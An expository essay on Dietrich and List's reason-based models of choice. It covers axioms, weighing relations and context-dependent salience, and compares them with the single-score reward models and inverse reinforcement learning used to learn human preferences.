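# Reason-based models of choice and their use in learning preferences

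## What are reasons, utilities and learned rewards?

Reason-based models of choice are formal theories of how an agent comes to rank its options. In such a model, the agent perceives each option as a bundle of properties, ignores some of them, and ranks the options by weighing the rest. Standard rational choice theory takes the ranking as given. The economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List have built the most developed reason-based model in a series of papers that began in 2011. Such models might also be useful in computer science, for building systems that learn what people want from their behaviour and judgements. Most of these systems learn a numerical score for each outcome, without the considerations behind it.

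### Preferences, utilities and choices

Suppose an agent ranks apple above banana and banana above coconut. This ranking is a *preference order* if it is complete (for any two fruits, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other) and transitive (if apple ranks at least as high as banana, and banana at least as high as coconut, then apple ranks at least as high as coconut). A *utility function* represents the ranking by giving higher numbers to the fruits the agent prefers. Apple, banana and coconut could get 2, 1 and 0, or 100, 7 and −3, because only the order of the numbers matters. On this modern notion of utility, the preferences come first and the numbers only represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes it from an older notion, on which utility was a quantity of pleasure and people preferred whatever gave them more of it.

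An observer can't see an agent's preference order directly, but can record the agent's *choice function*, which assigns to each context the option or options the agent chooses there. For now, a context is just the set of fruits on offer. The table gives the choices of two imaginary people, Iris and Otto, in an example adapted from Dietrich and List (2016), *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*.

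| Fruits on offer | Iris chooses | Otto chooses |
|---|---|---|
| apple, banana, coconut | apple | apple |
| apple, banana | apple | banana |
| apple, coconut | apple | apple |
| banana, coconut | banana | banana |

Iris's choices follow from the order apple, banana, coconut, but no preference order produces Otto's. He takes the apple from all three fruits, so he would have to rank it at least as high as the banana. Yet when only the apple and the banana are there, he takes the banana alone, so he would have to rank the banana higher. Otto breaks a condition called property alpha, which requires that an agent who chooses something from a large set also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. Removing a coconut he was never going to eat should not change his choice. Someone who breaks the condition is not necessarily confused, since a guest too polite to take the last piece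 of fruit can break it in the same way. Dietrich and List think it is good that some patterns are impossible, because a theory that could fit any choices would be untestable.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed reversing the inference and defining preference by choice. Under this idea, called *revealed preference*, an agent reveals that it ranks x at least as high as y when it chooses x from a set that also contains y. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that an agent who chooses x when y is available never choose y and reject x in another context that offers both. Iris's choices satisfy this axiom, but Otto's violate it. When a choice function covers every context and satisfies the axiom, an observer can construct a complete and transitive order from it. Samuelson wanted to do without mental states, and most economists have not gone that far, but according to the Stanford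 Encyclopedia of Philosophy they still use the method to derive preference orders from observed choices and to test whether people have such orders.

### Reasons

A preference order can summarize someone's choices accurately and still explain them poorly. Dietrich and List imagine asking a person why they became a teacher and not a banker. "Because I preferred it" explains little. A better answer is that the person saw teaching as a way to contribute to society and promote learning, saw banking as a way to make money and support the economic status quo, and ranked the first pair of features higher. A preference order alone also doesn't predict choices that involve new options. Iris's order covers three fruits, and we can't extend it to a pear without some idea of what she liked about the apple.

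Philosophers use the word "reason" in two senses. A *normative reason* is a consideration that bears on what someone ought to do, whether or not they notice it. A *motivating reason* is a consideration for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a dinner guest who thinks of a joke that is funny but will embarrass the person across the table. Both facts are normative reasons, the first for telling the joke and the second against. If the guest tells it because it is funny and never considers the other person, only its being funny is a motivating reason. In another of the entry's examples, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks because her husband's company sells low-sugar ones. Child obesity gives her a good normative reason for the tax, but her motivating reason is the benefit to her husband's company.

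Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, treat a reason as a proposition that is true of some options and false of others. It is a motivating reason if it may affect the agent's actual preference for the options of which it is true, and a normative reason if it may affect the preference the agent ought to have. Their theory deals mainly with motivating reasons, including those that ought not to move people, although they argue that the same formal framework can also be interpreted normatively.

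### Scores from comparisons

Machine learning has two main ways of finding out what people want. The usual one for language models is to ask people to compare answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline. Developers take a pretrained model and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. They then show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model* to the judgments. The reward model is a function r that returns a single number for each answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly under r, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Developers use comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

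The step from verdicts to numbers usually goes through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. On this model the probability that a person chooses x over y is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

If the apple scores 2 and the banana 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so the person should take the apple roughly three times in four. The probability rises to 0.88 against a coconut that scores 0, and it is one half when two fruits have equal scores. Fitting the model means adjusting r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

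The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and the data can never determine their absolute level. But the sizes of those differences matter. Scores of 100, 7 and −3 expressed Iris's order as well as 2, 1 and 0, but here they would predict that she almost never deviates from it. The formula still assumes, as a utility function does, that each option has one score, whatever else is on offer.

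In practice, r is a large neural network. Engineers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a small component that computes one number from the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. In the simplest version, that number is a weighted sum of the quantities that make up the representation. There are 4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, a small language model, and 12,288 in GPT-3. None of them comes with a label such as "accurate" or "polite".

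### Scores from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from what people do and, assuming their behaviour is already good, looks for the reward function it maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, taking a reward function and searching for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

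The basic form is clearest in Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivating case is driving on a highway. A driver trades off a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently and still could not write down the weights. So they assume that the reward in a state s is a weighted sum of known features,

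R(s) = w · φ(s)

where φ(s) lists how far each feature is present in the state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w lists the unknown weights. If a collision had a weight of −0.9 and the middle lane a weight of 0.1, then cruising in the middle lane would earn 0.1 per moment and a crash there −0.8.

Abbeel and Ng add up each feature over a drive, which is a long series of states, counting later states for less. They average these sums over many drives and call the resulting totals feature expectations. The value of a policy (a rule for acting in each state) is found by multiplying each total by its feature's weight and adding the results. Their algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and that policy's feature totals, and repeats until no weights leave the expert more than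 a tiny margin ahead. A mixture of the policies found then has nearly the same feature totals as the expert, so it must do nearly as well as the expert under the true weights, whatever they are.

Because the guarantee holds for any weights, the algorithm does not need to find the right ones, but Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that it may not find them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this difficulty is general. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well in the environment where the observer recorded it, and can lead to different behaviour once the environment changes. The method has still been useful. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

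### What a score leaves out

Both methods produce a score, but nobody can tell from the score alone which considerations led to it. Liu and colleagues give an example from a real set of comparisons. Someone asked two language models who the South African president was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is always good to check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which could have been because it was correct, because it was cautious, or because it was fuller. The record contains only the question, the two answers and the verdict, which are consistent with any of these reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry training models the verdict but not which dimensions decided it or how much each of them mattered. The reward model has to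 infer this missing information from statistical patterns across similar comparisons.

Often it can. If the data also contain blunt correct answers next to cautious wrong ones, the fitted scores will start to separate accuracy from caution. The problem remains wherever two considerations favour the same options throughout the data. In the fruit example, Iris might have a friend, Mia, who makes the same choice as her in every row of the table. The apple costs 30 cents and grew 20 kilometres away, the banana costs 50 cents and came 8,000 kilometres, and the coconut costs two dollars and came 10,000. Iris buys whatever is cheapest, while Mia buys whatever has travelled least. They have the same choice function, preference order and utilities, so a reward model fitted to either of them would also fit the other.

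Now the shop gets in a local pear at 90 cents and an imported mango at 40 cents. Iris takes the mango and Mia takes the pear. An observer could not have predicted this from the scores 2, 1 and 0. Naming the features in advance does not solve the problem either, because an observer who lists price and distance can reproduce every earlier choice by putting all the weight on either one.

A single choice between the pear and the mango would be enough data to tell the two women apart. But someone has to know to ask about that choice, and a score that fits all the choices so far doesn't show which one to ask about next. A learner that kept "cheap" and "local" as separate hypotheses about what counts could at least look for choices where the two hypotheses make different predictions.

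This suggests two possible targets for a learning system. A *value-structured target* is a single score over outcomes, and the learner succeeds when the score reproduces people's choices. A *reason-structured target* specifies separately which considerations count and how they weigh against one another. For Iris, it would specify that price counts, that distance does not, and that cheaper is better. A learner that had distance in place of price would be wrong about her, even if it predicted every past choice correctly.

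Current practice is mostly value-structured. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a preference-based approach, often called reward or utility, dominates both the theory and practice of making AI systems do what people want. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes scalar reward models as still standard, but criticizes them for compressing very different preferences into one number.

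The line between the two targets is not always clear. The weighted sum in Abbeel and Ng resembles a list of weighted reasons, but the designer picks the list, and the algorithm can succeed with the wrong weights. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by asking a person to pick the better of two clips of an agent and mark which of several predefined reasons lay behind the choice. The network learns to predict these marks along with the score. The predicted preference between two clips still comes from the Bradley–Terry formula and a single number for each clip.

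## How can preferences be built from reasons?

Iris buys the cheapest fruit and Mia buys the fruit that has travelled least. Dietrich and List's 2013 theory describes such a difference using the set of reasons that motivate an agent and a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of reasons. Together, these determine the agent's preference order over the options. If different reasons start to motivate the agent, the order can change even though the weighing relation stays the same.

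### One agent, many preference orders

Standard theory gives an agent a single preference order, while Dietrich and List give it one for each set of reasons that could motivate it. They write M for the set of motivating reasons, and x ≿_M y means that the agent ranks x at least as high as y when motivated by the reasons in M. The agent holds only one of these orders at a time. The others describe how it would rank the same options if different reasons motivated it. In one of their examples, a policy maker who cares only about cheap oil prefers invading an oil-producing country to investing in renewable energy, but might prefer the investment after starting to care whether a policy leads to war.

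Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain how a proposition gets into M, but they sketch some possibilities. Perhaps the agent only needs the concept. Someone who never distinguishes between an odd and an even number of grains of sand can't be moved by the difference. Perhaps the agent has to understand what the proposition describes, in which case a policy maker who knows which policies lead to war but has no sense of what a war involves would remain unmoved. Or perhaps the agent has to pay attention to the proposition or use it as a criterion. The theory works with any of these accounts. It also allows some sets of reasons to be psychologically impossible, for example because thoughts about money crowd out charitable ones.

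### Two axioms and a bottle of Bordeaux

Two axioms connect the preference orders in the family.

**Axiom 1.** The agent is indifferent between any two options of which the same motivating reasons are true.

**Axiom 2.** If additional reasons start to motivate the agent, but none of them is true of x or y, the agent's preference between x and y stays the same.

By Axiom 1, if Iris cares only about price, she must be indifferent between two fruits that cost the same, however far each has travelled. By Axiom 2, if someone starts to care whether there is Bordeaux at dinner, this should not change how they rank two dinners without wine.

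Dietrich and List discuss a man who would rather eat at McDonald's than at an organic vegan restaurant for teetotallers. Then the thought of Bordeaux starts to move him, puts him in a more sophisticated frame of mind about food, and makes him prefer the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so he seems to violate Axiom 2. They reply that the story leaves out a reason. Along with the Bordeaux, he has started to be moved by the proposition that the food is sophisticated, which is true of only one of the restaurants.

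That seems right about this diner, but a defender of the axiom could give the same reply to any counterexample. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, accept that one can read such axioms in two ways. They can be psychological claims, which might turn out false if we have an independent way to find out what moves a person, or they can be conditions on describing the person correctly, in which case a violation only shows that someone has listed the wrong reasons.

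The theory can be tested only with extra assumptions, but *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2013) shows that a modest one is enough. Suppose that at most three properties can be salient for a person at once. The person can then distinguish at most 2³ = 8 kinds of option, so anyone who sorts options into nine levels of preference refutes either the theory or the assumption. Similarly, the Bordeaux story would test the theory if a psychologist specified in advance which considerations the mention of Bordeaux brings to mind.

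### From the axioms to a weighing relation

According to Theorem 1, an agent satisfies both axioms if and only if there is a single weighing relation ≥ over combinations of reasons such that, for every possible M and all options x and y,

x ≿_M y if and only if {R in M : R is true of x} ≥ {R in M : R is true of y}.

To compare two options, we list the reasons that are true of each, remove those that don't currently motivate the agent, and use the weighing relation to rank the two sets that remain.

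Suppose that in state M the agent sees x as the bundle of reasons S and y as the bundle T, and that in another state, M′, it sees two different options, x′ and y′, as the same two bundles. A single weighing relation can exist only if the agent decides both comparisons the same way. To prove that it does, consider a state with only the reasons that M and M′ share. This state includes all of S and T, so the reasons dropped from M are true of neither x nor y, and by Axiom 2 the preference between x and y is the same as in M. Likewise, the preference between x′ and y′ is the same as in M′. In the shared state, the agent sees both x and x′ as S and both y and y′ as T. By Axiom 1 it is indifferent between x and x′ and between y and y′, so the two comparisons must have the same result.

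The argument assumes that the shared state is psychologically possible. Dietrich and List assume this throughout, and in *Where do preferences come from?* they show that the theorem can fail without it.

Reason-based models leave open what the weighing relation is. It could be a set of judgements about which combinations of reasons are better, or only a set of dispositions to prefer some combinations to others. In either case, the agent need not be able to report it.

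Their main example has two possible reasons, A ("health care is available to everyone") and C ("health care is cheap for me"), and four options, one for each way the reasons can be true or false. The weighing relation ranks combinations of reasons as {A, C} > {A} > {C} > ∅, where ∅ is the combination with no reasons. We can reproduce this ranking by giving A a weight of 2 and C a weight of 1 and adding the weights of the reasons that are both true and motivating.

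| Reasons that move the agent | Universal and cheap | Universal, not cheap | Cheap, not universal | Neither | Preference order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | strict, from left to right |
| A only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | both universal systems tie, above the other two |
| C only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | both cheap systems tie, above the other two |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all four tie |

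An agent moved only by A prefers expensive universal care to cheap care for only some people, and an agent moved only by C has the opposite preference. Both rows use the same weights.

The axioms exclude most of the possible families of preferences here. If we allow ties, there are 75 ways to order four options, so there are 75⁴ (about 31.6 million) ways to pick one order for each of the four states. Only 75 of these satisfy the axioms. The order that the agent holds when both reasons move it fixes the whole weighing relation, which in turn fixes the other three orders. An observer who knew this one order, and knew which reasons were moving the agent, could therefore predict the agent's preferences in the other states.

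### Three cars and a circle

Each preference order in the family is transitive, but Theorem 1 does not guarantee that the weighing relation behind them is. Dietrich and List show this with an example of a market with only three types of car.

| | Fast | Big | Environmentally friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster Hummer | yes | yes | no |
| Sports Beetle | yes | no | yes |
| Family Hybrid | no | yes | yes |

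Their imaginary buyer is indifferent between the cars when all three properties matter, and also when none does. When a single property matters, the two cars that have it tie above the third. When two properties matter, the buyer has these preferences:

| Properties that matter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast, big | Hummer | Beetle | Hybrid |
| big, friendly | Hybrid | Hummer | Beetle |
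| fast, friendly | Beetle | Hybrid | Hummer |

These preferences satisfy both axioms. In each row, the best car has both of the properties that matter and the other two have one each, so the order of those two shows how the buyer ranks single properties. When speed and size matter, the Beetle counts only as fast and the Hybrid only as big. The buyer ranks the Beetle higher, so {fast} > {big}. In the next row, the buyer ranks the Hummer, which now counts only as big, above the Beetle, which counts only as friendly, so {big} > {friendly}. In the last row, the friendly Hybrid ranks above the fast Hummer, so {friendly} > {fast}, which completes a cycle.

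The buyer never faces this circle, because three cars never appear as merely fast, merely big and merely friendly in the same state. When all three properties matter, every car has two of them. This changes if we add a Ferrari that is only fast, an old diesel van that is only big, an Eco-Prius that is only friendly, and a Trabant that is none of these. A buyer to whom all three properties matter then has to rank the Ferrari, the van and the Prius transitively, and therefore has to rank {fast}, {big} and {friendly} without a circle. The preferences in the table would then violate the axioms, so the buyer would have to give up at least one of those preferences.

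Theorem 2 generalises the remedy. Dietrich and List call a set of possible reasons *weakly independent* if, for every consistent combination of them, exactly those reasons are true of some option. They also assume that any two possible motivational states are both contained in a larger possible one. Under these conditions, an agent satisfies the axioms if and only if a complete and transitive weighing relation generates its preferences.

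How much the circle matters depends on how we interpret the weighing relation. A circle is odd but possible if the relation is a set of dispositions, but much harder to make sense of if it is a set of judgements, because speed can't be better than size, size better than friendliness and friendliness better than speed. The remedy may not require more cars to exist, since the theory's options are whatever the agent has preferences over, and people can have preferences about cars that nobody sells.

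### When weights add up

The health-care weights of 2 and 1 illustrate an important special case. Suppose that every possible reason R has a numerical weight w(R), which is positive if the reason counts in favour of an option and negative if it counts against. The agent adds up the weights of the motivating reasons true of each option and prefers the option with the higher total:

x ≿_M y if and only if Σ w(R) over the R in M true of x ≥ Σ w(R) over the R in M true of y.

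Many people picture the weighing of reasons as the additive model does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of Sarah, who has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. If she is only a little tired, her promise outweighs her reason to rest. On the additive model, we could give the promise a weight of 3 and resting a weight of 1, and the promise would keep its weight of 3 whatever else was true of the visit.

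That last assumption is *atomism* about reasons, the view that a reason has the same weight in every situation. *Holism* is the view that its weight can depend on what else is present. A promise usually counts in favour of doing what one promised, but a holist might say it has no weight if one was forced to make it. Philosophers usually debate this about normative reasons, but the same question arises for motivating ones.

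Suppose a dinner guest likes fish with white wine and meat with red, and equally dislikes the other two pairings. Let F be the proposition that the main course is fish and R the proposition that the wine is red. Fish with white wine is then the bundle {F}, and meat with white wine is ∅. The guest prefers {F} to ∅, so F must have a positive weight. The guest also prefers meat with red wine, {R}, to ∅, so R must have a positive weight too. But the guest dislikes fish with red wine, {F, R}, as much as ∅, so the two weights would have to add up to zero, which is impossible if both are positive. The general theory can represent these preferences because its weighing relation ranks whole combinations and can place {F, R} wherever the guest does.

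An atomist can reply that the list of reasons was incomplete. If we add the reason that the wine suits the food, and give F and R no weight of their own, the additive formula works again. In the 2011 paper, Dietrich and List similarly suggest merging interacting features into one composite feature. So the dispute between atomism and holism is partly about what counts as a single reason, and atomism excludes very little if composite reasons are allowed without limit.

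Dietrich and List identify the stronger version of Axiom 2 that rules out such interactions. Under this version, a newly salient property may change the preference between two options only if exactly one of them has it. The dinner guest violates this condition. When only the main course matters, the guest prefers fish with red wine to meat with red wine. When the colour of the wine matters too, the preference reverses, although both options include red wine. Dietrich and List defend only the weaker axiom because they don't want to exclude people like this guest from the start.

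In *The Composition of Reasons* (2013), the philosopher Campbell Brown points out that a single pencil can be five inches long, but only a group of pencils can be scattered around a room. Judgements about the overall strength of several reasons are typically like the scattering, in that they apply to the reasons together. The general weighing relation also treats combinations of reasons as wholes, which makes it flexible but leaves much more to specify. The additive model needs only 20 weights for 20 independent reasons, but those reasons form more than a million combinations, and the general theory allows each combination its own place in the ranking.

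### Uncertain outcomes and actual choices

So far the agent has compared options whose properties it knows. To cover uncertainty, Dietrich and List let the agent compare *prospects*, which are probability distributions over options, and assume that in each motivational state it ranks them by expected utility. Axiom 1 applies as before to options that are certain. Axiom 2 now says that newly motivating reasons can't change the preference between two prospects if both give those reasons zero probability of being true. When the possible reasons are weakly independent, the agent satisfies both axioms if and only if its preferences come from a single *weighing function* W, which assigns a number to each combination of reasons. In state M, the utility of an option is

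u_M(x) = W({R in M : R is true of x}),

and the agent prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

In the health-care example, let W be 3 for {A, C}, 2 for {A}, 1 for {C} and 0 for the empty combination. A risky reform has an even chance of producing care that is both universal and cheap or care that is neither. A safe reform is certain to produce care that is universal but not cheap. If both reasons move the agent, the risky reform has an expected utility of 1.5 and the safe one 2, so the agent chooses the safe reform. If only cheapness moves the agent, the expected utilities are 0.5 and 0, so it chooses the risky reform.

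The sizes of the numbers now matter, as they did in the Bradley–Terry model. If W({A}) were 1.2, the ranking of the combinations would be the same, but an agent moved by both reasons would prefer the risky reform. W need not be additive. Standard expected utility theory is the special case in which M never changes and contains enough reasons to distinguish all the options.

In the 2011 paper, Dietrich and List also consider a looser version, in which the axioms apply only to outcomes that are certain to occur. The agent's attitude to risk can then vary with what is salient. For example, someone might be cautious when only money matters but reckless when excitement matters. The attitude to risk can't vary in this way if the axioms also apply to lotteries.

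As usual, the agent in state M chooses from the available options whichever it ranks at least as high as all the others. A change in M can change what the agent chooses from the same set. But as long as M stays fixed, its choices follow from one preference order, so the theory can't account for Otto, who took the banana only when the coconut was gone.

To account for people like him, Dietrich and List let M depend on what is available. Suppose the car buyer is moved only by the properties on which the two cars on offer differ. The Beetle and the Hybrid differ in speed and size, so the buyer takes the Beetle. The buyer also takes the Hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle. No preference order could produce these three choices, but each follows from the same weighing relation. Dietrich and List later built their 2016 theory around this dependence of reasons on context.

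### Changing one's preferences without learning anything

In standard theory, an agent's preferences over fully described outcomes never change. Someone may stop wanting to take an umbrella after seeing the forecast, but only because the forecast changes their beliefs about the outcome. Dietrich and List doubt that all changes of preference come from changes in belief. They describe a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity, a workaholic who changes priorities after an illness, and a person with racist preferences who gives them up after bonding with a neighbour. They explain these cases by saying that different properties of the options have begun to motivate these people, and they find it unsatisfactory to say that the people have only acquired information.

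Such a change can reverse a player's choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Dietrich and List assume that the players weigh a combination of properties by adding up the payoffs mentioned in it. A self-interested player, who is moved only by properties of the form "I get this much", defects because 3 is more than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 is more than 0 if the other player defects. When the other player's payoffs become salient too, cooperating gives a total of 4, against 3 for defecting, if the other player cooperates, and 3 against 2 if the other player defects. The player therefore cooperates in either case, despite having known all the payoffs from the beginning and still adding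 them up in the same way.

In this theory a property is either present or absent, which is awkward for matters of degree such as fuel consumption. The 2011 paper therefore represents options as points in a space with several dimensions, only some of which are salient. Axiom 1 carries over directly. In its simplest form, the other axiom says that when a further dimension becomes salient, the preference between two options can change only if they differ on that dimension. Dietrich and List need only a slightly weaker version. If preferences are continuous and at least three dimensions could each affect them on their own, the axioms hold exactly when the agent's utility function has the form

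u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j) over the salient dimensions j in S,

where x_j is the position of the option on dimension j and v_j is the value that the agent attaches to that position. Here additivity follows from the axioms. With five dimensions, five value functions are enough to generate the agent's preferences in all 32 possible states.

Suppose an SUV scores 8 for convenience and 2 for energy efficiency, while a small car scores 5 and 7. A buyer who thinks only about convenience prefers the SUV, by 8 to 5. If efficiency also becomes salient, the buyer adds the two scores and prefers the small car, by 12 to 10. Dietrich and List use a similar example to explain why small cars became more popular in Europe and the United States. They argue that people had always known that SUVs use a lot of fuel. They admit that energy costs were also rising, and they only presume that a change in preferences would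 remain after allowing for the price of petrol.

Dietrich and List's political example has more evidence behind it. They cite a 2003 study by Miller and Schofield, who found that income and class strongly predicted how Americans voted in 1960, but that by 2000 voting had become increasingly divided by race. Several states switched parties between those elections. These shifts are consistent with different issues becoming salient to voters, but Dietrich and List acknowledge that parties can also change their positions. Voting patterns alone don't distinguish between the two explanations.

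Dietrich and List accept that a defender of fixed preferences can describe some of these changes as learning, but they see several obstacles to describing all of them that way. Such a defender might say, for instance, that the businessman discovered what a life of charity would be like. One obstacle is that someone who learns by Bayes's rule must already have given some probability to every outcome that later matters, and so can't have been unaware of it. Learning also rules possibilities out for good, which makes it hard to explain why someone's preferences switch back and forth with the situation, unless we assume the person has beliefs about an enormous number of finely described outcomes. And people sometimes protect themselves against their own future preferences. An alcoholic stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, the tempting properties of wine will become salient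 and he will want to drink. If only new information could change his mind, he would have no reason to avoid the bar.

The alcoholic is a good counterexample to the view that all preference change is learning. He is weaker evidence for a stable weighing relation, because his behaviour would make equal sense if entering the bar made him give more weight to a pleasure he was already thinking about. Other formal theories allow the importance of reasons to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes a model by de Jongh and Liu in which Alice, a house buyer, ranks her criteria as cost, then quality, then neighbourhood. Of two houses, she prefers the one that does better on the first criterion where they differ. Reordering the criteria can change her preferences, even if all three mattered to her before and still do.

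Dietrich and List's model keeps the weighing relation fixed, so it can explain such a change only by a reason entering or leaving M. That may be correct for a workaholic who had stopped thinking about his family. It is less plausible for one who thought about them constantly and gave them more weight after his illness. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change the weighing relation as well as the reasons that move a person.

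## How can reasons explain choices that change with the context?

Otto takes the apple from a bowl that also holds a banana and a coconut, but when the coconut is gone, he takes the banana. A fixed set of motivating reasons can't explain this. In Dietrich and List's 2016 theory, the context can change both which properties the agent cares about and which properties an option has.

### The polite guest

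The economist Amartya Sen gave an example of the second kind. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing, out of politeness. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote Sen's version of the two choices:

C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y},

where C is the guest's choice function, x is taking nothing, and y and z are apples. The guest takes y from the larger set but not from the smaller one, and so breaks property alpha, as Otto does. Yet the behaviour makes sense, because the second apple makes it polite to take the first. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

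Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, agree that the guest is not irrational. They contrast the guest with a diner from a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa. The menu lists steak and fish, and the diner orders fish. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the diner switches to steak. In his experience only good restaurants serve those dishes, and he wants steak only if the kitchen can cook it well.

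The diner reverses his choice just as the guest does, but for a different reason. He wants a good steak all along, and the longer menu gives him information about whether he will get one. Unlike the diner's goal, the guest's can't be described without mentioning the available options, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket.

### Three kinds of property

Whether it is polite to take an apple depends on what surrounds it. Dietrich and List therefore attach properties to pairs (x, K), where x is an option and K is a context. Each property P has an extension [P], the set of all pairs that have the property. There are three kinds of property.

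| Kind | Depends on | Formal condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option property | the option only | if (x, K) has it, so does (x, K′), for every context K′ | a yoghurt is low-fat |
| Context property | the context only | if (x, K) has it, so does (x′, K), for every option x′ | the shop stocks premium brands; it is a hot day |
| Relational property | both | neither condition holds | a yoghurt is the cheapest on the shelf |

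Context properties and relational properties are both *context-related*.

Besides the set of available options, a context can specify the default, the temperature, the background music, or whether the agent is sober. A supermarket playing classical music and the same supermarket playing pop are then different contexts, even though they sell the same goods. Different properties can also apply to exactly the same things. For example, "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" describe the same foods, but shoppers may respond to them differently.

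Before explaining anyone's choices, the modeller lists the properties that might matter. We write B(x, K) for the bundle of listed properties that option x has in context K, and B(K) for the context properties among them.

### The reasons structure

A *reasons structure* has two parts, a salience function M and a weighing relation ≥. The salience function assigns each context K a set M(K) of salient properties. The weighing relation ranks bundles of properties the same way in every context.

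Dietrich and List place one restriction on salience, the *invariance constraint*:

if B(K) = B(K′), then M(K) = M(K′).

Two contexts with the same context properties must make the same properties salient. If an agent cares about different things in two contexts, the modeller therefore has to identify a context property that differs between them. Without this constraint, a modeller could explain any odd choice by saying that the agent happened to care about something else that day.

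The agent then chooses in two steps. First it sees each option as the bundle of its salient properties,

x_K = B(x, K) ∩ M(K),

and then it chooses whatever ranks at least as high as everything else available:

C(K) = {x in K : x_K ≥ y_K for every y in K}.

If several options qualify, they tie. If the weighing relation has gaps or cycles, no option may qualify in some contexts, and then the structure does not explain the agent's choices.

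This is enough to explain Otto's four choices, which no preference order could produce. Suppose that the fruits cost what they did for Iris, with the apple cheapest and the coconut most expensive, and that the banana is sweet but the apple is not. Suppose also that seeing a two-dollar coconut makes Otto think about money. When the coconut is there, only prices are salient, and he ranks lower prices above higher ones. He therefore takes the cheapest fruit each time, choosing the apple from all three, the apple over the coconut, and the banana over the coconut. When the coconut is not there, only sweetness is salient, and he likes sweet fruit, so he takes the banana over the apple.

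### Four guests and a fruit basket

Dietrich and List illustrate the theory with four imaginary guests at a dinner party, where a fruit basket can contain apples, bananas and chocolate-covered pears. The example uses five properties. "Big", "medium" and "small" are option properties. "Chocolate-offering" is a context property, true whenever the basket contains a chocolate-covered fruit. "Polite" is a relational property, true of a fruit that is not the last of its kind in the basket.

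Bonnie always takes the biggest fruit. Pauline politely avoids taking the last fruit of a kind and considers size only after that. Coco doesn't mind which fruit he gets unless the smell of chocolate makes him hungry, and then he takes the biggest. William chooses like Pauline until he smells chocolate, when he stops being polite and chooses like Bonnie.

Bonnie and Coco have the weighing relation {big} > {medium} > {small}. Pauline and William have

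{big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small}.

Suppose the first basket holds two small apples and a big banana, and the second holds the same fruit plus one small chocolate-covered pear.

| Guest | Salient without chocolate | Salient with chocolate | First basket | Second basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | sizes | sizes | banana | banana |
| Pauline | sizes, polite | sizes, polite | an apple | an apple |
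| Coco | nothing | sizes | any fruit | banana |
| William | sizes, polite | sizes | an apple | banana |

In the first basket, Bonnie sees each apple as {small} and the banana as {big}, so she takes the banana. Pauline sees each apple as {small, polite}. Because the banana is the only one of its kind, she sees it as {big}, which she ranks lower, so she takes an apple. Coco sees each of the three fruits as the empty bundle, so they tie. William sees this basket as Pauline does, but when the pear is added, politeness stops being salient for him. He then sees the apples and the pear as {small} and the banana as {big}, so he takes the banana.

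An agent's motivation is *context-variant* if M(K) differs between contexts, as with Coco and William. It is *context-related* if M(K) contains a context property or a relational property in at least one context, as with Pauline and William. Bonnie's motivation is neither, so a preference order over fruit is enough to describe her.

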